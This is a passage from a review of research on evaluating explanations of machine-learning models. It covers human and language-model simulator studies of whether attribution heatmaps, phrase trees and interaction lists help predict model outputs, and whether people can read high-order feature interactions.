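3. Measure how much each region stands out from the regions connected to it in the tree.
4. Add the importance of large regions to the smaller regions inside them.
5. Lay the regions whose total exceeds a threshold over the original image.

The fourth step is meant to prevent misleading highlights. Without it, if a dog's eyes are important to a dog classifier, the method might highlight the owner's eyes too. The dog's eyes also inherit importance from the dog's face, so they score higher than the owner's.

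The tree is therefore part of the calculation, but people see only a single map of highlighted regions. They cannot see which regions merged or how the score changed with each merge. Their answers can show whether the map helps them identify a model's bias, which is what Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to test, but not whether they can use a hierarchy. For the tests with people, the researchers chose a version with larger minimum regions because its results were more stable, although another version performed best in the automatic tests.

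### Learning with explanations, then predicting without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a test that avoids several of these problems. People study a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its outputs for new inputs without explanations. They have to learn something general about the model, because a phrase or highlight that gives away the label of one input cannot help with the new ones.

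Each experiment had three rounds. In each round, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They could look back at the training examples so that the test would not depend on memory. Each participant belonged to only one group:

- **Explanation:** six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method.
- **No explanation:** one group saw only the images and predictions.
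- **Uninformative explanation:** one group saw heatmaps computed from the image without using the model. This checks whether people do better merely because a heatmap makes them pay more attention.

The main measure compares participants with the group that had no explanation:

utility = (accuracy at predicting the model after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them).

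The final score combines the three rounds, and a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

Colin and colleagues ran the test on three image tasks. In the first, a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background instead of the animal. In the second, a classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the model was wrong on half of the images, so people who just named the animal would predict the model's answers badly. The HEDGE study lacks this control, and a reader could match the model most of the time by judging the review.

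They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per group.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
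| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, helped most with the huskies. Participants who studied its heatmaps predicted the model's output correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. On the leaves, the significant gains came from Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped with the foxes. A method that helps with one task can therefore fail on another, which is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from a survey on film reviews.

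Colin and colleagues also checked whether a deletion test could have predicted these results. They found no clear relationship between a method's deletion score and its usefulness; if anything, it was slightly negative. With the husky and leaf images, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. They warn that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful.

The data are too weak to support so strong a warning. Each task compared only six methods, and with six points even a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of statistical significance, so a moderate relationship could easily be missed. Deletion scores also have known faults as measures of faithfulness, such as relying on unfamiliar masked inputs, so a poor correlation may reflect a bad measure. It is safer to conclude that HEDGE's lead in deletion tests is no substitute for a test with people.

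They also examined two other explanations for the failures. One was that some heatmaps are too complicated, which they measured by how well a standard image format could compress each heatmap. The method with the simplest heatmaps was the most useful for the huskies, but complexity did not explain why every method failed on the foxes.

The other explanation did better. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. For example, if a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn where to look but not which feature of the ears matters. Phrase trees may have this problem less because a highlighted phrase is already specific. But a similar problem could arise with how phrases combine, if people see a score change at some point in the tree but cannot tell what rule produced the change.

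Colin and colleagues' design would suit phrase trees well, although they tested neither text nor hierarchies. For the model described earlier, which scores "not bad" as strongly negative, people would study several reviews with trees, including one that shows this score. They would then predict the model's label for a new sentence such as "the acting is not bad". Someone who had learned from the tree would answer "negative", while someone relying on ordinary English would answer "positive". Comparing their answers with those of groups shown word scores or a plain list of phrases would reveal whether people need the tree to learn this.

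The mistaken interaction that Singh and colleagues found could be tested in a similar way. If the LSTM gives praise for a cast more weight than a complaint about the film, people who have studied the tree should be able to predict the LSTM's errors on other reviews with that combination. If their predictions are no better than those of people who saw no tree, either the diagnosis was wrong or it applied only to that sentence.

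Such a study would need more people than Colin and colleagues had. With about 30 people per group, SmoothGrad's 12-point lead over no explanation was significant for the huskies, but Integrated Gradients' lead of almost 10 points was not. The benefit of a tree over a plain list of the same phrases is probably smaller. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many people. At the $1.40 per participant that Colin and colleagues paid, five groups of 120 people would cost $840 before fees.

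## Language models used in place of human readers

Recruiting hundreds of people to test every new explanation method is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. This model, called the simulator, predicts the output of another model, the target, once with explanations and once without. They use the gain in accuracy as a measure of simulatability. Accuracy means agreement with the target's output, so a perfect simulator must also reproduce the target's mistakes.

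*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the main reasons for using models in place of human readers. In an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, people learned from only 16 or 32 examples, and the differences between many explanation methods were not statistically significant. A model in the reader's place can learn from thousands of examples. People's preconceptions about a task can also make it harder for them to predict a model's output when it differs from their own answer.

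Their simulators received explanations during training but not during the test, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment with people, so the explanations could not reveal the answers. If they also received explanations during the test, a method could highlight the first word of every text the target classifies as negative and the second word of every text it classifies as positive, and the simulator would score 100%.

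The score also depends on how the simulator is trained to use the explanations. In one test, a BERT simulator learned from 600 film reviews to predict human labels, and scored 75.5% without explanations. It scored 81.5% when training pushed its attention towards passages that human experts had highlighted, but 75.2% when it had to predict these highlights as a second task instead.

### Phrase pairs, word pairs and single words

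*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* used simulators to compare its three forms of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the framework, describes the procedure:

1. Train a simulator with the same architecture as the target, BERT or BART, to predict the target's labels from plain text.
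2. Train another simulator on the same texts with the top-ranked explanation marked by symbols. All three forms of explanation mark the same number of distinct words.
3. Test both simulators on new texts. The second simulator sees explanations here too.
4. Subtract the first simulator's F1 score from the second's. F1 is a measure of agreement that accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

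The table gives the gains in F1 points, with the range over the three base methods.

| Dataset and target | F1 without explanations | Gain, phrase pairs | Gain, word pairs | Gain, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 84.7 | 2.0–4.2 | 0.6–1.9 | 1.0–2.7 |
| FEVER, BERT | 80.0 | 3.8–5.2 | 2.6–4.3 | 1.7–3.9 |
| SNLI, BART | 79.9 | 6.6–7.9 | 3.6–4.7 | 1.5–8.3 |
| FEVER, BART | 73.4 | 1.8–7.2 | 1.3–5.5 | 0.7–6.7 |

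The framework's researchers report that phrase pairs gave the highest simulatability in nine of 12 comparisons (ten in their detailed scores), with gains of up to 7.9 points. But single words gained 8.3 points in the comparison where phrase pairs gained 7.9.

Phrase pairs usually scored higher than single words, with a median lead of about one point. The researchers drew 4,000 test examples per dataset and split them into training, validation and test sets for the simulators. If 800 were in the test set, a score near 85% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so many of these leads could be due to chance.

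The result also depends on how the simulator receives the explanation. When the researchers added the selected words to the end of the text instead of marking them, phrase pairs led in all six comparisons for BART but only two of six for BERT.

These comparisons have no random baseline, although the framework's other tests do. Random phrase pairs had already matched human annotations better than single words did on FEVER, so they might help a simulator too.

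The thesis dismisses the risk of leakage because the explanations contain only words from the input. But the choice of words can still reveal the label, as in the example with the first and second words. A method that usually selects antonyms when the target predicts a contradiction would give the simulator a strong clue. The antonyms may be a real reason for the prediction, but a test that shows explanations for the new texts can't distinguish that case from one where the selected words only reveal the label.

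### Sentences and single words

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared larger differences in scale. They explained answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0. The attribution method MExGen first found the sentence that most influenced an answer, then the most influential words inside it, which gives a two-level hierarchy.

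A template turned the result into a statement such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'". The simulator, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the target's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exact matches across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
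| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Hong and Roth conclude that sentences give enough context to predict the target, while isolated words do not. One of their examples suggests a simpler reason why single words fail. When asked who patented an engine, the target answered "Arthur Woolf", and the explanation's top word was "Arthur". The simulator already had the target's answer, so this explanation added almost no information.

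Hong and Roth's formal description gives the simulator the passage, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains only the two questions, the target's first answer and the explanation. If they used that prompt, the simulator had to guess answers about a passage it had never seen, and the sentence may have helped simply by supplying part of the missing text. The sentence about Woolf gives the date of his invention, so the simulator could use it to answer a follow-up question about that date whether or not the sentence had influenced the target.

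Results with randomly chosen sentences partly support this explanation. Those sentences raised Llama's exact matches by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence MExGen chose. Hong and Roth infer that most of the gain comes from choosing the right sentence. But a sentence that answers one question may also be more likely than a random one to help with the next question, particularly since SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones.

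The large gain also did not appear in two other tests. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama. Hong and Roth also trained a small Qwen model to imitate each target's answers and, in one version, its explanations too. The trained model received no explanations during the test. Training on the top sentences changed exact matches by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. The sentences therefore helped a simulator that could read them while answering, but training on them did not measurably improve predictions of the target's answers to new questions.

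### Which level of a hierarchy to show

The results of both studies favour showing units larger than a single word. A phrase tree would then show phrases first and let the reader open them to see the words, since a bottom row of word scores may give too little context. The evidence for any particular size is weak. Hong and Roth's sentence explanations averaged about 36 words, while each word explanation had ten, nine of them from the template. When the unified framework controlled for the number of words, the advantage of phrases was much smaller.

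Showing two levels together did not help in Hong and Roth's study. With GPT-5-mini as the simulator, adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, even though the simulator still had the full sentence. With DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.9 points either way. The drop may therefore be specific to how GPT-5-mini responded to the longer template, and it is not a good reason to avoid showing people several levels.

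Neither study showed how smaller phrases combine into larger ones. A simulator given the scores for "very good" and "not very good" might learn how the target handles negation, which neither a sentence nor a pair of marked phrases would show directly.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether simulators use explanations at all. They tested three types:

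- **Concepts** describe themes that a method finds inside the network, such as "dentistry, teeth".
- **Word attributions** came from LIME in the main comparison.
- **Rationales** are written justifications from a language model.

The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks included sentiment, news topics, emotions and professions. The experiments did not test phrase trees or interaction lists.

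In the fullest version of the test, a simulator read 20 texts with the target's predictions and explanations, then predicted the target's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The target was wrong on half of the selected texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

The three simulators other than Llama had average scores of about 64% to 68%, and concepts generally added only one to three points. Among these three, word attributions gave a significant gain only with Qwen, and rationales gave none. Llama did significantly worse with word attributions and rationales than without them.

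Small gains could simply mean that the explanations were poor. Poché and colleagues propose instead that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, and they looked for signs of this:

- **The predictions barely changed.** Different prompts led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time on average, even when one prompt contained only a task description and the class names.
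- **The simulators followed the correct labels.** On IMDB film reviews, every simulator gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time when it saw no examples. Across all prompts, agreement with the target was only 45% to 53%.
- **The content made little difference.** For one group of professions, one method linked "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another mentioned only scholarship and professors, as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 71.2%.
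- **Harder tasks showed larger gains.** Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

Explicitly telling the simulator to copy another classifier generally lowered its score. The IMDB result is the best evidence that the simulators bypassed the explanations, because they had a clear opportunity to follow the target classifier but followed the true sentiment instead. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

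One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples what each label means, but an explanation can then score higher just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only names the predicted class. It scored just 0.2 points above no explanation when the real names were visible. Hiding the names raised that margin to 13.8 points, more than any real concept method achieved, even though the explanation contains no information about how the target reached its prediction.

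They recommend several controls:

- include many of the target's mistakes in the test;
- add an explanation that only leaks the label, as a baseline;
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each separately;
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

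The simulators in their study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning. A more capable model might follow explanations better, but it would also be better at solving the task directly.

### Which gains are in doubt

Hong and Roth's gain from sentences is the most doubtful. GPT-5-mini clearly responded to the sentences, but it may have used them to answer the question instead of to predict the target model's answer. A control that Hong and Roth ran on step-by-step reasoning supports this possibility. Llama's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 24.0 points, and Qwen's reasoning improved predictions of *Llama's* answers by 22.8. Most of the benefit of the reasoning therefore came from information about the passage. Hong and Roth do not report the same control for sentences.

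The gains from phrase pairs are also in doubt, though for a different reason. The framework's simulators were trained on the target's predictions, so Poché and colleagues' results for prompted models do not apply directly. However, like the crowd workers in the HEDGE study, these simulators could match the target most of the time just by giving the correct label:

| Dataset and target | No explanation | Best score with phrase pairs | Always giving the correct label (approximate) |
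|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 84.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| FEVER, BERT | 80.0 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| SNLI, BART | 79.9 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| FEVER, BART | 73.4 | 80.6 | 84.9 |

The last column is the target's own F1 score on the test set. Better task-solving alone could account for the entire gain on FEVER and most of the gain on SNLI. Marking "women" and "men" may help a simulator detect that two sentences contradict each other without giving it any information about BERT. Separate scores for the examples the target got wrong would show whether the phrases did more than help the simulator solve the task.

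The poor results for single words are also doubtful. If a simulator can bypass explanations, it may fail to improve even when given one that a person would find useful.

### The missing comparison with people

The framework's researchers defend using simulators by citing Pruthi and colleagues for a strong correlation with human studies. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), however, reports a significant difference between the human and automated results in the same work, and notes that the automated test did not try to reproduce the human one.

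People may also gain less from explanations than the language models that stand in for them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for a simple linear model.

In another paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used both people and language models, but the explanations were the models' own verbal accounts. No study seems to have given the same phrase trees or interaction lists to both people and simulators, so it is unknown whether a simulator would even rank two trees in the same order as people.

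Researchers could give the test with the model that misreads "not bad" to both people and several simulators. They should compare the answers to each sentence as well as the average scores, because people might improve by learning the rule about "not bad" while a simulator gains as many points by classifying the other sentences more accurately.

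## Whether people can read high-order interactions

None of the experiments with people or simulators gave them a list of Harsanyi dividends to read. One objection to such lists is that nobody could read them, because a list is exactly faithful only when it is complete, and a complete list is far too long and strange. Phrase pairs draw the opposite complaint, since people recognise them easily but they do worse in deletion tests.

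### Corrections to corrections

For ten or twenty features, most of the 2^n dividends involve at least four features at once.

| Features in the interaction | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 190 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,140 |
| 4 or more | 848 | 1,047,225 |
| Total, with the empty set | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

At five seconds per entry, ten features would take 85 minutes to read. Twenty would take two months, day and night.

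Single entries are hard to read too. For example, the −2 for "not", "very" and "good" is the difference between the interaction of "not" and "good" when "very" is visible (−5) and when it is masked (−3). It differs from the score of the phrase, which is −3, and from the effect of adding "very" to "not good", which is −1. The entry is a change in an interaction, which is itself a change in one word's effect. English has ordinary words for negation and emphasis, but not for a change of this kind. An entry for four words would be harder still to describe, because it would measure how a fourth word changes the three-word entry.

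The sign of an entry can also mislead. Suppose a review contains four words like "boring", and any one of them lowers the score from 0 to −2, but adding more of them doesn't change it further. The AND list then has 15 non-zero entries: −2 for each single word, +2 for each pair, −2 for each trio and +2 for all four. Seven of the 15 are positive, although no combination of these words scores above −2. Someone who sees +2 beside "boring" and "disappointing" will think the pair raises the score, unless they also add the −2 for each word. A single OR interaction can replace all 15 entries, but only when the model follows a rule this simple.

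In one of Li and Zhang's examples, a network that classifies three-dimensional objects, the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the score for "motorbike", although all three are parts of a motorbike. In *shapiq*, a paper on a software package for computing interactions, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a negative interaction as redundancy. On that reading, the three parts together add less than the smaller combinations would suggest, but they may still raise the "motorbike" score overall. To find out, a reader would have to add up all seven entries that involve only these parts.

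In one medical example, a combination of features has a negative coefficient even though its joint effect is positive. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, explain a model that predicts whether hospital patients with Covid-19 will survive. For one patient aged 55, they list the 13 largest of 2,516 coefficients from NSHAP, a method that gives Harsanyi dividends when it includes every order. The combination of age, hypertension, diabetes and race has a coefficient of −9.0 percentage points, which seems to mean that these four facts together lower the patient's predicted chance of survival. But their joint effect also includes the coefficients of the smaller combinations among them. Eight of these are on the list and add up to +37.4 points. The other six can be at most 3.6 points each in either direction, or they would be on the list too. The joint effect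 of the four facts must therefore be at least +6.8 points.

### What people have managed to read

*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested a related skill, interpreting graphs of statistical interactions. The participants, 30 academics according to the University of Queensland (2005), saw bar graphs with an incomplete verbal description of the interaction and had to complete the description. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and a typical comment about the four-way interactions was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance.

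If the same limit applies to dividends, 848 of the 1,024 entries for ten features are at or beyond it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers chose a task that people could not easily break into smaller steps, while adding up dividends is easy to do one step at a time. Someone might therefore correctly calculate an output using a five-word entry without understanding what the entry means.

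Laypeople may struggle to read interactions between even two features. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults around Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI about four imaginary decisions: pricing a house, checking diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and preparing for an exam on birds. The researchers walked participants through paper cards showing 12 forms of explanation or background information, and participants selected, ranked and combined the ones they found useful. The interaction card was a heatmap that used colour to show how two features, such as age and body weight, jointly affect a prediction. Only a few participants could interpret it correctly, while all understood the card that scored features one at a time.

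This finding comes from interviews, with no exact count or scored test. The cards contained placeholder values instead of a real model's output. A heatmap also covers many combinations of values, while a dividend is one number for one input, so the two may not be equally hard to read. The display seems to be part of the problem, because at least one participant described an interaction unprompted, explaining that a small, recently built house could cost much more than a larger, older one.

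Single-feature scores led some participants in the EUCA study to assume that the features acted independently. One planned to focus on blood sugar because calorie intake had a lower score, ignoring the connection between the two. Leaving out interactions to simplify an explanation can therefore mislead people.

People trained in machine learning also have difficulty reading high-order interactions. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents an interactive tool that adds features to a chart one at a time. In its running example, a curve shows predicted bicycle rentals by hour of the day. Selecting "weekend" draws a new curve based on weekend data, and selecting "winter" narrows the data again. An optional view splits each change into the new feature's main effect and its interaction with the features already selected. For winter, the main effect lowers predicted rentals at every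 hour, while the interaction lowers them further in the morning and raises them slightly in the evening.

Five people with a lot of machine learning experience tried the tool. After a guided tutorial on the rental data, they worked alone on data about diabetes risk, answering questions and thinking aloud. All five came to understand the curves for several features, some with help, but all struggled with the view that separated the interaction. Three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues report no test of whether those three were right, and suggest that the view may need major changes or a longer tutorial. The tool as a whole still scored 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, so a tool can get a good overall rating even when people struggle to read one of its displays.

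Five participants are too few to tell us much about how common the problem is. But the same people used both views, so the difference between the two is still informative. They could follow what the model predicts when several conditions hold together, but had trouble with the part of the prediction due to the interaction alone. For "not very good", that would favour showing the total scores (−2 for "not good" and −3 for the whole phrase) rather than the dividends (−3 and −2). Each total would be easier to understand, but a complete list would be just as long.

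Both the EUCA study and FINCH used displays designed for tables of data. Neither tested a phrase tree or a list of word combinations. Readers may do better with these because they already know how to combine words.

Muschalik and colleagues warn that displaying high-order interactions could overload users with information and lead them to misinterpret explanations. Their software offers many formulas, and they note that users can make mistakes by choosing an unsuitable one. They also say that wider adoption may require evaluation with people. The warning is somewhat credible because they promote these explanations themselves, but they did not test it.

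### Keeping only the strong interactions

Advocates of interaction lists reply that people need to read only the salient interactions, not the complete list. Li and Zhang found 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, which would take about two to seven minutes to read at five seconds each. One participant in the EUCA study asked for a system that points out only the pairs of features that matter.

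A shorter list is easier to read through, but the threshold selects entries by strength, so a salient entry can still involve five features. To find the total effect of those five, a reader needs up to 31 entries, and the threshold may have removed some of them. For example, a list of the three strongest dividends for "not very good" omits "not" on its own, so a reader would conclude that the word has no effect by itself, although the model gives it −1.

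Even 80 simple entries may be too many. The EUCA paper describes an earlier experiment in which 600 crowd workers read sets of decision rules. Adding rules or new features slowed people down much more than repeating features they had already seen. An interaction list repeats the same few features many times, which should help, but it has many more entries than a short set of rules.

Another reason to drop high-order interactions is that they tend to recur less in other networks, so many may be accidents of training. That is a good reason to leave them out of an account of what networks generally learn from the data, but a weaker one when explaining a single prediction, because the accidental interactions still contributed to it.

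Li and Zhang claim that interactions partly match human intuition, but they did not ask anyone to read or judge one. Their claim rests on sparsity and recurrence, which are results about networks, so it does not show that people can read interactions. The negative effect of handle, front wheel and front frame, for example, could recur on every motorbike and still make no sense to anyone who saw it.

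### Limiting the number of features per interaction

Another option is to show only single features and pairs, which means at most 55 entries for ten features and 210 for twenty. Tsang and colleagues note that some models built to be interpretable stop at pairs because people can plot each pair as a heatmap, while larger interactions can't be plotted as simply. The EUCA interviews suggest that even this is too much for many laypeople.

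A limit on size does not have to mean deleting the larger effects. Muschalik and colleagues include several formulas that move them into smaller entries instead. One of these, the Shapley Taylor index, keeps the dividends below the limit and divides each larger interaction among its subsets at the limit. With a limit of two, the trio's −2 adds about −0.67 to each pair:

| Words | Dividend | Entry with a limit of two |
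|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very | 0 | −0.67 |
| not, good | −3 | −3.67 |
| very, good | 1 | 0.33 |
| not, very, good | −2 | – |

The entries still add up to −3, and they predict the model's eight outputs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.21 for Shapley values. The hardest entry is gone, and accuracy is only slightly lower. But the list still has five non-zero entries, and it now shows an interaction between "not" and "very" that does not exist when the two words appear without "good".

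Muschalik and colleagues found that, on real models, adding pairwise interactions greatly improved faithfulness over Shapley values, and that higher limits were necessary where large interactions dominated. A limit of two features per interaction is therefore a reasonable default if researchers also report how much of the model's behaviour the explanation fails to reproduce. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the model uses only pairwise interactions or whether the formula has spread larger interactions among the pairs.

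A developer can also limit the size of the interactions in the model itself by using a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of small networks that each receive only a few features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that such models, tested on bicycle rentals, reached an accuracy of 0.916 with pairs, 0.918 with groups of three and 0.930 with groups of four. The average time to compute an explanation with a formal guarantee rose from about four minutes with pairs to 15 with groups of three. With groups of four, only 31.8% of the inputs yielded a usable explanation within an hour. In this test, stopping at pairs lowered accuracy only slightly, and the model had no larger interactions that an explanation could omit. This approach does not help people who need to explain an existing network.

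### Putting each feature in one group

Xu and colleagues shorten the list more drastically. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups so that each feature belongs to exactly one, and gives each group a single score. Ten features then need at most ten entries. The method looks for the division that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ · Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2,

where f(x) is the model's output, v(S) is the output with only group S visible, and both sums run over the groups. (The outputs are measured from a starting point of zero with nothing visible.) The first part measures how far the groups' separate scores are from the full output. The second counts the pairs of features that share a group, and λ sets the price of each pair. Without that price, the best answer would always be one group containing everything, which explains nothing.

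For "not very good", the possible divisions are:

| Groups | Sum of group scores | Squared error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| not / very / good | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| not very / good | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| not / very good | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| not good / very | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| not very good | −3 | 0 | 3 |

If λ is between 0.5 and 15, the best division joins "not" and "good" and leaves "very" alone. The method then calculates Shapley values with each group as one player, which gives −2.5 for "not good" and −0.5 for "very". This is easy to read, but it doesn't show that "good" is positive without "not", or that "very" makes it more positive. It also gives no prediction for the four masked versions that show only one of "not" and "good", which are half of the versions the dividends reproduce.

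Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, so iSHAP first tests every pair for an interaction, averaged over different sets of other visible features. It allows two features in the same group only if a chain of significant interactions connects them. Averaging can hide an interaction. For example, "very" and "good" have an interaction of 1 when "not" is masked and −1 when it is visible, so their average is zero if both cases count equally. They could still share a group because each also interacts with "not".

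Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on artificial functions with known feature groups and found that it recovered the groups more accurately than NSHAP. Those functions suited iSHAP because each feature belonged to only one group. They also used seven real datasets and several types of model. For each test, they mixed the features of two real inputs, used the two explanations to predict the model's output, and compared the prediction with the actual output. iSHAP had an R² above 0.9 for support vector machines and random forests. On credit data it reached 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and NSHAP reached only 0.6 to 0.7. A complete list of coefficients is exact for masked versions of one input but not for mixtures of two, so NSHAP can do worse on this test even with thousands of coefficients.

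The mixing test is based on an experiment in which people study explanations and then predict a model's output. Xu and colleagues replaced the people with a calculation, so their results show how much information the explanations contain for a reader who never makes a mistake. They claim that iSHAP is as interpretable as single-feature scores, but they have no evidence from users. The claim is plausible because the explanations are short. In their example of bicycle rentals, NSHAP gave 751 non-zero values, while iSHAP showed one group for a dry and fairly warm winter day and another for a Saturday with little wind.

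For the Covid-19 patient, iSHAP reduced 2,516 coefficients to six groups. The most important group combines age, hypertension and diabetes. The three features' separate effects total 10.2 points, and their interaction adds 18.6. Xu and colleagues explain that hypertension and diabetes harm a 55-year-old patient less than they harm the mostly older patients in the data. This explanation is much clearer than the −9.0 in the full list.

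But iSHAP shows no interaction for race. In the full list, three of the five largest coefficients combine race with age and other conditions. The five listed interactions that involve race have a total strength of 31.3 points but add up to only 5.1, because positive and negative effects largely cancel. iSHAP's criterion compares the groups only with the output for the complete input, so iSHAP can discard effects that cancel there with little effect on the criterion. Someone checking the model for racial bias would want to see these interactions, since they might not cancel if one of the patient's other conditions were different.
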